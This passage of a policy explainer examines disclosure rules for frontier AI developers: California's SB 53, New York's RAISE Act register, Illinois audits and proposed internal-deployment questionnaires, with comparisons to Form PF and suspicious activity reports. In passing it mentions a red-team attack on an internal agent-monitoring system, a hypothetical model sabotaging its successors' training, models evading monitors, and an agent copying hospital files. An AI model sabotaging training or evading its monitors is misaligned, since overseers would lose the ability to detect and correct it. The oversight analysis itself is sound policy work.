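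California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws regulate who may offer audits, and a company that is audited may reduce its legal liability.

### A list of questions in place of a summary

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar summaries in the form of confidential quarterly reports on risk from internal use, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They object that nobody has specified what such reports should contain, and they supply a list of questions.

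Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems on which development depends. Other researchers use the term for models that only the developer can access. Charnock and colleagues also count models that customers can use, because the danger comes from what the model can reach inside the company. Heron Mini would count, however small it is, because it edits the company's code.

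Their questions fall into four categories:

| Category | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to the released ones? What share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models? How do these models score on public tests of AI research skills? |
| Usage | What tasks do they do? Do they run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? |
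| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls are in place? Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access? What does it do when a model behaves worryingly? |

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The share of inference compute that goes to internally deployed models is useful to know because a model given more computing power to work on a problem can do more than its training compute would suggest. A rising share may also be a sign that a company is handing more of its research to AI.

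The company may measure inference in operations, chip-hours or tokens, however, and the choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose in one month Calder's staff run 10 trillion tokens through Heron for research and 90 trillion through a small public model for office work. Heron's share is 10% of the tokens. If each Heron token takes 20 times as many operations as one of the small model's, Heron's share of the operations is 200 ÷ (200 + 90), or 69%. A regulator using this question would need to choose one unit for every company.

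Most of the other questions need descriptive answers, so the list is less itemised than it looks. Charnock and colleagues accept that answering every question would burden companies, and they name four to start with. Three cover the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and the safety mitigations. The fourth, the only one that would produce a number, covers the share of pipeline changes that a human expert reviews.

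The paper proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. The company judges which changes are significant, as it would under a catch-all duty, but the 90-day limit means a wrong judgement delays the information by at most three months. SB 53 has no such limit, although the paper describes the law's schedule as quarterly.

### Calder's answers in both forms

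Calder might file this summary with Cal OES in April:

> Calder used its framework to assess the risk of catastrophic harm from internal use of Heron. Staff use Heron for software engineering and research support. Automated systems monitor Heron's activity, and staff oversee significant changes to critical systems. Calder found no material increase in risk since its previous assessment and considers the remaining risk low.

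In July it might file the same text again. Suppose Calder also had to answer six of Charnock and colleagues' questions:

| Question | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internal inference going to internally deployed models, in operations | 30% | 65% |
| Time Heron usually works without human steering | Minutes | Hours |
| Tasks | Writing and testing code | The same, plus generating training data and testing new models |
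| Changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | 95% | 60% |
| Attempts to make Heron fool its monitors | One, in February | None |
| Employees with access | About 300 | About 1,500 |

An official who read only the two summaries would conclude that nothing had changed. The answers show what to ask Calder about first: Heron now helps to train and test its own successors, people check much less of what goes into the training pipeline, and Calder hasn't tested its monitoring since Heron took on the new work. This doesn't prove that Heron is dangerous, but an error or deliberate sabotage by Heron could now pass into the next model unnoticed.

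The items leave out the reasons behind the figures. The changes Calder stopped reviewing may all be trivial, such as corrections to comments in the code, in which case the fall to 60% would matter much less. A summary is the natural place to explain this, so the best filing would include both the figures and a few paragraphs on them.

Percentages can also mislead. Suppose the training pipeline went through 1,000 changes in the first quarter, 5% of them without human review, and that share rose to 40% in the second. If there were 1,000 changes again, the number without review would rise from 50 to 400. But if Heron had helped Calder's engineers make 4,000 changes, it would rise to 1,600. The question would be much better if it also covered the total number of changes.

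Unlike figures for training compute, these answers can't be checked without Calder's own records, because no physical quantity limits how many changes its engineers review. But if Calder falsely gave a figure of 60%, an auditor or an employee could disprove it by counting entries in the code history. It would be very hard to disprove a claim that Calder had overseen "significant changes", because Calder decides which changes are significant. Requiring companies to give numbers would therefore make it easier for the attorney general to prove a false statement.

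Charnock and colleagues concede that reports are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since published frameworks create a record that regulators can hold against them. The strength of that deterrent depends on how specific the frameworks are, and a report can be incomplete without being dishonest. The paper describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have described that system accurately in a report without knowing about any of them.

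METR later assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. Such assessments test a company's safeguards much better than a questionnaire does, but they require the company's consent.

The list doesn't ask how many internal deployments a company has at any one time. Charnock and colleagues considered that question but dropped it as a lower priority. Without it, Calder could answer every question about Heron and leave out Heron Mini, and the official would have no total to compare the answers with. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to draw up an inventory of internally deployed models anyway to answer the other questions, so handing over a count, or the inventory itself, would take them very little extra work.

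### Does the detail give away research strategy?

A rival would like to see Calder's answers, because the jump from 30% to 65% suggests that Calder is relying on Heron to speed up its research, and the list of tasks shows where Heron is useful. Charnock and colleagues take this objection seriously. They also worry about safety, because a company that learned a competitor had moved much more of its computing power to internal use might rush to automate its own research.

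Their main reply is that developers can give regulators more detail than they give the public. Calder could publish a sentence saying that staff use Heron to write code and generate training data, and give the figures to Cal OES or to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish some facts after a short delay, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a released one.

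Developers could also publish relative figures. If Calder's internal use of Heron rose from 2 × 10^24 operations in one quarter to 5.5 × 10^24 in the next, it could report an index that rose from 100 to 275. Readers would see the growth without learning how much computing power Calder has. But a regulator couldn't use the index to compare Calder with Alder, so it would still want the real figures.

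Companies already volunteer some of this information. Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to debug the training run for new versions of Codex. These statements show that such facts aren't always too secret to publish, although companies prefer to publish flattering ones.

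SB 53 already provides for confidential filing, which protects trade secrets fairly well, so trade secrecy doesn't justify giving the state only a summary. Confidential filing does less to address security concerns, because a description of Calder's monitors could help a thief or a model trying to evade oversight. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending such documents through secure channels like those auditors use, though it would be safer still for officials to read them at Calder's offices.

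They don't fully answer the worry about reputation, because confidentiality can't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. They argue that finding problems early is in the developer's interest, which is true over the long run, but the embarrassment is immediate. Like Kolt and colleagues, they also worry that disclosure may discourage companies from examining themselves. SB 53 makes this worse by requiring a summary of "any assessment", so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. A question about the share of reviewed changes avoids the problem, because Calder can answer it from its records whether or not it has assessed the risk.

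### How specific a framework should be

An official can also compare Calder's summary with its public framework. If the framework said that a human expert reviews every change to the training pipeline, a figure of 60% would show that Calder had broken its own rule, and the state could fine it. If the framework required only "appropriate human oversight", the same figure would not show a violation.

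SB 53 gives companies a reason to prefer vaguer promises, because they can be sued for breaking specific ones. A company can also change a specific promise, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. But companies also compete on reputation, and some will write detailed frameworks to reassure customers and their own staff.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists the level of detail in frameworks, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's working group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53. Under a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose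 the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

Companies have most of the expertise, which is a good reason to let them choose their methods but a much weaker reason to let them choose how precisely they report what they did. Officials can verify a company's claim only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. A rule could let Calder choose its own monitoring and still require it to state how many changes nobody reviewed.

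Ziosi and her co-writers accept that California will need better ways to evaluate companies' claims and more information about serious incidents. Since finishing their work on the report, Chen has joined Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the writing group has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Reports on the use of AI to build AI

A summary of catastrophic risk may leave out important changes that a company considers safe. If Calder concluded that letting Heron test new models created no catastrophic risk, its summary might not mention the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require companies to report the automation of AI research whether or not they thought it created such a risk.

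*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter. The reports would centre on "auditable metrics" and describe the state of human oversight. Developers would also have to report material changes within four business days. If Calder cut back human review on 10 April, Cal OES might not hear of it until July, if at all. Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would learn of it within a week if Calder considered the change material. The public would get only a yearly report that combined the companies' figures.

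ARI's blueprint would also cover companies that SB 53 leaves out. It applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At $2 per chip-hour, Heron's 100-day run on 100,000 chips cost about $480 million. If Calder had no products yet and was funded by investors, it would meet ARI's thresholds but would not count as a large developer under SB 53. It would not have to send Cal OES any summaries, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it released Heron.

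Under the blueprint, federal teams would also test the models, and a standing group of examiners, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, would inspect each company's safety practices. Tests can show that a company didn't respond when its model crossed a danger threshold, and inspections can show that it never ran the tests it promised. The testing and inspections would require a federal staff that doesn't yet exist. ARI says there is no healthy market of private verifiers to do the work in the meantime.

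ARI returned to the subject in October, proposing a framework that would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

Others want more of this information made public. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in the automation of their research. It recommends that Congress legislate on a narrower set of subjects: risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would also make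 public the scientific evidence on AI progress and on which research tasks AI can automate, as well as each company's own progress towards automation.

Publishing the figures would let outsiders check them, but it could also speed up the race to automate that worries Charnock and colleagues. Industry-wide figures, published quarterly instead of annually, would avoid some of that pressure and still show the trend. They would depend on accurate reports from each company. The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year.

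## New York's register of developers and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and both require safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. New York also keeps a register of developers. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

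The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The duty to register covers developing a model as well as releasing one, so a large company that trains a model in New York and keeps it for its own staff still has to register. Birch does not have to register, because it never trains a model above 10^26 operations. Neither does a laboratory that is funded by investors and earns less than $500 million a year.

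### What goes into the statement

Suppose Calder is a private company based in Ohio that sells Heron to customers in New York. Its statement might look like this:

| Required entry | Calder's answer |
|---|---|
| Legal identity and all business names | Calder Inc., also trading as Heron AI |
| Main address and every New York office | Columbus, Ohio; one sales office in Manhattan |
| Current owners of 5% or more | A founder (31%), the cloud company that rents it the Ohio cluster (14%), a venture fund (9%) |
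| Owners of 5% or more at any time in the past five years | An early investor that sold its 6% in 2025 |
| First, second and third contacts | General counsel, head of security, policy director |

The law's list does not cover Heron, its training compute, the Ohio cluster, the 41 datasets or the three places where Calder keeps the weights. The statement lists the cloud company only as a shareholder, so an official could not tell from it that the company also owns Calder's hardware.

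If Calder went public, it would have to list only owners of 50% or more, so with the same shareholders it would list none. DIGIT would lose little information about companies listed in the United States, where securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% declare their stakes, but it would have to look those stakes up.

Calder must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if it transfers ownership of the model or there is a material change to what it reported. The transfer rule is odd because the list has no entry for a model. If Calder sold Heron to a rival, it would have to file again, but the new statement could be identical to the old one.

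Failing to file, or to correct a false entry, can cost a company $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 a year. At $2 per chip-hour, Calder's Ohio cluster costs $200,000 an hour, so the fine for a full year would be less than the cost of running the cluster for two hours. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that contains the whole Act, also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to send in "a compliant document" that the Act requires. That wording probably covers the disclosure statement. The Act doesn't expressly let the office shut down an unregistered company's model, and The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

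Registration opened on 10 November 2026 through an online portal. According to a guide in the National Law Review, a developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing may act for the company, and submits the required information. The guide mentions no entries beyond those in the law, but outsiders can't check whether the portal asks for more because it is behind a login, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The law withholds only their contacts, so DIGIT could perhaps publish their owners too.

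### "All the information required by the office"

The table lists only the minimum contents of the statement. Section 1428 also requires it to contain "all the information required by the office", in a form that the office prescribes. DIGIT can therefore add a question that every large developer must answer, whether or not anyone suspects the company of anything, whereas the EU AI Office's power is to write to a company with questions. With a longer form, DIGIT could collect much of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to ask about in its quarterly questionnaires.

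Suppose DIGIT added entries for each frontier model, its training compute, the cluster used to train it and the cluster's owner. Calder would then have to file again after a material change to any of them. For example, it would have to tell New York if it moved Heron's next round of training to Norway, which the present list does not require. Because the statement describes a company rather than a single model, the office could also ask about models below the Act's threshold, such as Heron Mini.

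A developer could argue that the clause covers only information similar to the names, addresses and owners that the law lists beside it. DIGIT could also use Section 1429, which lets it make rules "as needed" to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include information gathered after an incident, companies' protocols, and copies of their frameworks. None of these is an inventory of models or clusters, but the examples aren't exhaustive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that California's law gives its agency no such broad power. Making a formal rule would be slower than changing the form, but the rule would be easier to defend in court.

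Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Act in December 2025, while objecting that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". But the amended version she signed in March 2026 leaves the office to decide how specific the register will be.

Before DIGIT asks for more, it would need to settle who can read the answers. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's public-records law but doesn't mention disclosure statements. This hardly matters for names and addresses. If Calder also had to list where it keeps Heron's weights, a journalist or competitor could request the list, and Calder would have to rely on the records law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. DIGIT could avoid the problem by asking only for facts that would do little harm if they became public, such as how many frontier models a company has and how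 much compute was used for each.

A longer form could also attract a federal challenge. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers consider New York's and California's laws prime targets. Federal agencies would find it hard to argue that a short list of owners and telephone numbers is a burden.

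### What the office can do with a list of owners

One use of the register is billing. Large developers pay the full cost of administering the Act in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or the number of companies. If the work cost $6 million a year and 12 companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. To charge by revenue, DIGIT would need figures that the listed entries don't include, so it may have to use its open-ended power to get them.

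In the first hour of an emergency, working telephone numbers for the three contacts are more useful to an official than an accurate description of a cluster. But the Act makes the first contact responsible only for "receiving inquiries" and sets no deadline for answering them.

Ownership matters because the revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue together. Suppose a holding company owns 60% of Calder and 60% of a small laboratory that trains large models but sells nothing. The laboratory counts as a large developer because of Calder's revenue, and it should have registered if it works in New York. Calder's statement would identify the holding company, and an official who looked up its other businesses could find the laboratory. The office could also compare statements and notice that the same cloud company holds stakes in several rival developers.

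Ownership percentages are an imperfect guide to control. A founder with 3% of the shares but most of the votes might not appear on the list, and neither would allied investors with 4.9% each. To find out who can overrule Calder's engineers, an office would have to ask about voting rights and board seats.

### After an incident

Suppose that on a Sunday in February 2027 a hospital network in Buffalo finds an AI agent copying files from its servers, and the network's logs point to Calder. DIGIT looks Calder up and rings the general counsel. These are some of the things its officials would want to know next:

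| Question | Answer in Calder's statement | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | None | Calder's deployment records |
| Did Calder's staff start it, or a customer? | None | Account and access logs |
| Is it running on Calder's machines, or has someone stolen the weights? | None | Security logs |
| Who can switch off the machines? | None; the cloud company is listed only as an owner | Calder's contract with the cloud company |
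| Who else has a copy of the weights? | None | An inventory of the copies, if Calder keeps one |

Calder also might not have to file an incident report. As in California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the intrusion did count, Calder would have 72 hours to report it, rather than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when Calder has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its investigation isn't finished. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Calder would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this alert doesn't replace the report to the state.

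The report itself needs only the same four entries as California's. Calder may amend it later, but doesn't have to.

A longer register that named the company running the Ohio cluster would let DIGIT call that company directly if Calder's staff were slow or confused. But only logs could show what the agent had done and whether anyone had copied the weights, and a register updated every few months would not contain logs. So the case for adding clusters and models to the form depends mainly on what the office could do before an incident, such as noticing a company that has grown much faster than its safety staff.

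### The office's staff and the other states

DIGIT would also need people to read the entries. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office hired its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect. Marc Gilman, its deputy director, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. His background suits designing forms and following up late filings, but the office would need engineers to judge whether a compute figure was plausible.

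The state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the attorney general created a unit in November to lead enforcement of the Act and give technical advice on other investigations. Her office has also advertised a whistleblower portal for technology workers.

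The charge on developers lets DIGIT grow without competing with schools and roads for money. It also gives the companies that pay for the office a reason to care about its size, since each new engineer will add to their bills.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. He points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, so he thinks New York needs no new law.

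Sharing summaries would let states compare what a developer tells each of them. If Calder told New York that Heron worked without supervision for hours at a time and told California that it worked for minutes, an official with both summaries would notice. That works only if the summaries contain such details, and neither state requires them. Sharing also raises a legal problem, because New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public-records law but can't change the records law of the state that receives them. A shared platform would also be a more attractive target for spies than a single state's files.

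### Inventories that banks keep themselves

DFS handles detail differently under its older cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, which applies to the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Each firm must assess the risks to its computer systems and keep an inventory of its assets, but the inventory stays with the firm. DFS reviews the risk assessments during examinations and investigations.

On 10 September 2026 the department sent its firms a letter on what it had found. Mondaq lists five recurring gaps in the firms' risk assessments, the first being that they did not cover all assets. Inventories were outdated or incomplete. Some firms had not identified where confidential information was stored or where it went, and some had left out cloud systems and outside suppliers. In *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026), WilmerHale expects examiners to use the letter as their standard,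 although the department presented it as guidance that creates no new obligations.

These accounts don't include a count of the firms with bad inventories, and the department learned of the gaps partly through investigations, which tend to involve firms already in trouble. Still, some banks don't know everything they own, even though they have far more practice with regulators than AI developers do. A list of Calder's clusters or weights could be incomplete for the same reason, and a penalty for false statements would do little to prevent honest omissions.

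An examiner at the firm's offices can look for omissions that someone reading a filing can't detect. She samples things she has found independently, such as servers in a hall or lines on a cloud bill, and checks whether each one is in the inventory. If 5% of the firm's systems were missing from it, a random sample of 60 systems would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Starting from the inventory and checking each entry against the machines would test only whether the entries were true.

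This method also keeps sensitive lists out of a government database. But it means DFS cannot search all the inventories at once, for example to find every firm that depends on a particular cloud provider, unless examiners collect that information separately.

DIGIT could borrow the method by making a rule that large developers keep an inventory of their models, clusters and copies of weights and produce it when the office asks. But the RAISE Act doesn't provide for examinations, so the office might have to accept whatever inventory the developer sent. It would also have to find examiners who understand training clusters.

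### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles California's law but adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers. An auditor can see a developer's test results, logs and internal rules, while the state sees the auditor's conclusion.

Audits have some advantages over filing. Calder's engineers can show an auditor how they monitor Heron without sending a description of the monitors to a state server. An auditor can ask follow-up questions on the spot and use the examiner's sampling method to look for missing models. Illinois also doesn't need to hire people who can read training logs. Auditors can serve clients in several states, so they may gain experience faster than a small public office could.

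The state loses the ability to compare developers. DFS could describe inventory gaps as recurring because its staff had seen many firms. If six auditors each visited two developers, each might dismiss a small gap, and nobody would notice that ten of the 12 developers had the same one. The state also can't go back to the details later to answer a new question.

The conclusion can mislead as well, depending on what the auditor measures a company against. In a law modelled on California's, the natural standard is the company's own safety framework. Suppose auditors visit Calder and Alder:

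| | Calder | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about changes to the training pipeline | "Appropriate human oversight" | A human expert reviews every change |
| What the auditor finds | Experts review 60% of changes | Experts review 99% of changes |
| Result | Complied | Did not comply |

An Illinois official who saw only the last row would worry about the wrong company. The state could largely prevent this mistake by having auditors submit a few figures with their conclusion, such as the share of changes reviewed and the number of models inside the company.

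The usual worry about audits is that companies choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again. Developers will also know that some auditors are easier to satisfy. A public register of auditors with enforceable rules on independence would help, and California has begun to regulate who may offer AI audits. A shortage of auditors may be the more immediate problem, since Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. With few qualified auditors, developers have fewer to choose from, but the state also can't easily disqualify a bad one.

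New York could use Illinois's audits to fill in its own register. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the California, New York and Illinois laws together already set a de facto national standard, so most companies that register with DIGIT will probably need an Illinois audit as well. DIGIT could require each registrant to attach its latest audit report to its disclosure statement, under the clause on "all the information required by the office". Companies would object less to sending an existing report than to filling in a long new form. But DIGIT would have to decide whether to keep the reports confidential before the first ones arrived, because auditors would write much more cautiously if they expected their findings to be made public.

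## What financial supervisors learned from itemised holdings and open-ended reports

People who design AI rules often borrow from finance. New York gave its AI register to the department that supervises its banks, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's, and Kolt and colleagues cite finance as a field where firms report routinely. Finance is useful evidence because US regulators have used both an itemised form and an open-ended reporting duty for more than a decade, and Congress's auditors have counted how often officials open some of the reports. However, long use alone doesn't show that a reporting requirement works.

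### Form PF

Hedge funds, private equity funds and other private funds publish little about what they hold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the firms that manage them, called advisers, to report on them to the government. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted a confidential form for these reports, Form PF. Its main purpose is to supply data to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of regulators that watches for dangers to the whole financial system.

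The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), a proposal to shorten the form, describes the law behind it. The law lists seven subjects, including a fund's borrowing, its positions and its exposure to trading partners that might default, and lets the SEC add "such other information" as it finds necessary. This list is about as loose as the one in the EU's AI Act. In both cases officials added the precision later in a form, though only Form PF is compulsory.

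An adviser registered with the SEC must file if it and its related persons together manage at least $150 million in private funds. A company like Birch therefore could not stay below the threshold by dividing its holdings among affiliates. Hedge fund advisers with at least $1.5 billion answer many more questions and file every quarter. They must also report any of eight kinds of event within 72 hours, such as an extraordinary loss or a failure to meet a lender's demand for more collateral.

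In the first round of Form PF filings, 2,305 advisers reported on 18,015 funds, according to WatersTechnology's *As SEC Grows Analytics, Form PF Data Quality Should Sharpen*. The SEC told Congress in 2015 that it was using the data in examinations and investigations of advisers. According to Hedgeweek, another of the SEC's annual reports lists risk monitoring, guidance to filers and work with other regulators among the uses. Lofchie's *Treasury Department Researchers Analyze Form PF Data* describes how the Treasury's Office of Financial Research used the filings to trace borrowing by private equity funds and the companies they control.

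Officials can use the filings to describe an industry whose reported gross assets grew from $8 trillion in 2013 to over $25 trillion in early 2025, but it is harder to show that the filings have prevented any harm. If the council noticed a dangerous build-up and persuaded a fund to reduce it, it would have little reason to say so publicly. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that earlier amendments burdened advisers "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data", as quoted in Newsfile's *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens* (2026). He is defending his own proposal to cut the form, but the agencies have published little that would refute him.

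### What the fields add up to, and what they miss

Most of the important answers on Form PF are in dollars, so officials can add them up. Suppose ten hedge funds each hold $2 billion of one company's debt. The $20 billion total is alarming even if no single position is, because all ten funds might have to sell at once. No fund's managers can see that total. The text of the form, as the agencies amended it in 2024, has fields for such concentrated positions. The agencies now propose to drop those fields and have an adviser describe its largest losing position when it reports an extraordinary loss. Officials would then learn of the shared position one fund at a time, after the price had fallen.

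Totals are reliable only if filers count in the same way, and for years they did not. Many hedge funds have a master fund, which trades, and several feeder funds, which collect investors' money and pass it to the master fund. Advisers could report the whole structure as one fund or each part separately. The agencies concede that this obscured risks and made complex structures hard to compare.

The effect can be large. Suppose feeder X has $1 billion of investors' money and no debt, while feeder Y has $1 billion of investors' money and has borrowed another $3 billion:

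| | Investors' money | Assets | Fall in assets that wipes out investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder X | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Feeder Y | $1 billion | $4 billion | 25% |
| Reported together | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |

An official who saw only the combined row would think the structure could survive a 30% fall, although feeder Y would already have failed. The 2024 amendments generally require separate figures. Advisers complained about the extra work, and the agencies now propose to let them include in the combined figures any feeder that keeps no more than 5% of its assets outside the master fund, Treasury bills and cash. An AI developer could produce the same distortion by averaging. If Calder's engineers reviewed 60% of the changes to Heron's training pipeline and 99% of the changes to a harmless model's, a company-wide figure might look reassuring.

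Fixed fields also miss anything their designers did not think to list. The SEC's *Enhancing Private Fund Adviser Reporting Data* said the form needed better data on trading vehicles, which are separate legal entities that funds trade through and that can borrow on their own account. The form also required only advisers to the larger hedge funds to report whether investors could withdraw their money.

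Private credit, meaning loans that funds rather than banks make to companies, is a more recent case. The 2026 proposal would let officials identify funds active in that market and invites comments on what else to ask. SIFMA's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Private Credit Funds*, a letter from trade associations, replies that the form already covers these funds' borrowing, strategies and trading partners. Both positions can be true, because the figures may all be in the database but officials can't easily find the right ones without a label.

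### Raising the threshold, and delaying the fields

The agencies propose to raise the general filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. Their estimates show how little of the money they would lose sight of:

| Filing threshold | Registered private fund advisers that file | Funds reported | Gross assets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million (current) | 70% | 83% | 96% |
| $500 million | 53% | 76% | 95% |
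| $1 billion (proposed) | 40% | 68% | 94% |
| $4 billion | 22% | 51% | 87% |

Almost half of current filers would stop filing, and the share of assets covered would fall by two percentage points. The threshold for detailed hedge fund reports would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, and those reports would cover 81% of hedge fund assets, down from 92%.

The agencies can make these estimates because every registered adviser also files Form ADV, a shorter public form with basic information about its funds, which gives them a total to compare Form PF against. The US register of company owners, another itemised scheme, has a much wider exemption. A March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that had to report, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Searches by the six agencies with access had fallen sharply before the rule,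 and they generally stayed low through March 2026.

Changing a detailed form takes a long time. The CFTC and SEC adopted the last big set of amendments to Form PF on 8 February 2024, and advisers were to comply from 12 March 2025. The agencies' *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) announces the fourth postponement, to 1 July 2027, nearly three and a half years after adoption. Until then advisers may file the old version. The agencies admit that officials will not have the new information if markets are shaken in the meantime.

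Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the third postponement, charging that the agencies were delaying the amendments "as long as it takes – to undo them", as quoted in Findknowdo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. The latest notice partly supports her charge, since its main reason for waiting is that the agencies may repeal parts of the amendments. It also says that many advisers may already have paid for much of the software needed to report under them.

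### Suspicious activity reports

Banks, casinos and many other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury about transactions that might involve money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. A SAR has some fixed fields, but its core is a narrative in which the firm explains what looked wrong. The firm decides what counts as suspicious, so the duty works much like a catch-all.

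The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports (SARs). Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that firms filed 4.3 million SARs in the 2022 fiscal year, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million, or more than 13,000 a day, in 2025.

Such reports can reveal things that no form had a field for. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes how officials used suspicious activity reports to trace about $9 billion of suspected Iranian transactions in 2024. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* summarises another analysis, which drew on 67,540 reports linked to human smuggling. Different kinds of firm had noticed different signs, such as senders with no verifiable connection to the recipients, or travel agencies that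 might be arranging migrants' transport. FinCEN then publishes alerts about new patterns, including one in 2024 on fraudsters' use of deepfakes, and banks can adjust their monitoring.

It is much less clear how many of the 4.8 million reports anybody uses. FinCEN's yearly figures include the number of searches (63.9 million in 2025) but not the share of SARs that an investigator opened. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports help them, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones were useful.

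The best figures come from two agencies that investigate crimes. At the Internal Revenue Service, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened in 2025 originated in a report to FinCEN, and 89.3% of those reports were suspicious activity reports (SARs). About one investigation in ten therefore began with a SAR, a substantial contribution. The service also says that 88.6% of its new cases had at least one report on the main suspect. This is weaker evidence of SARs' value, because banks must also report large cash transactions whether or not they suspect anything, and two thirds of the suspects had such a report on file.

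Subjects of investigations in five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, or 0.4% of that year's filings. This share understates the reports' usefulness, because more than 460 agencies can search the database and a report may become relevant years later. But even if the true share were ten times higher, 96% of SARs would not concern a known suspect.

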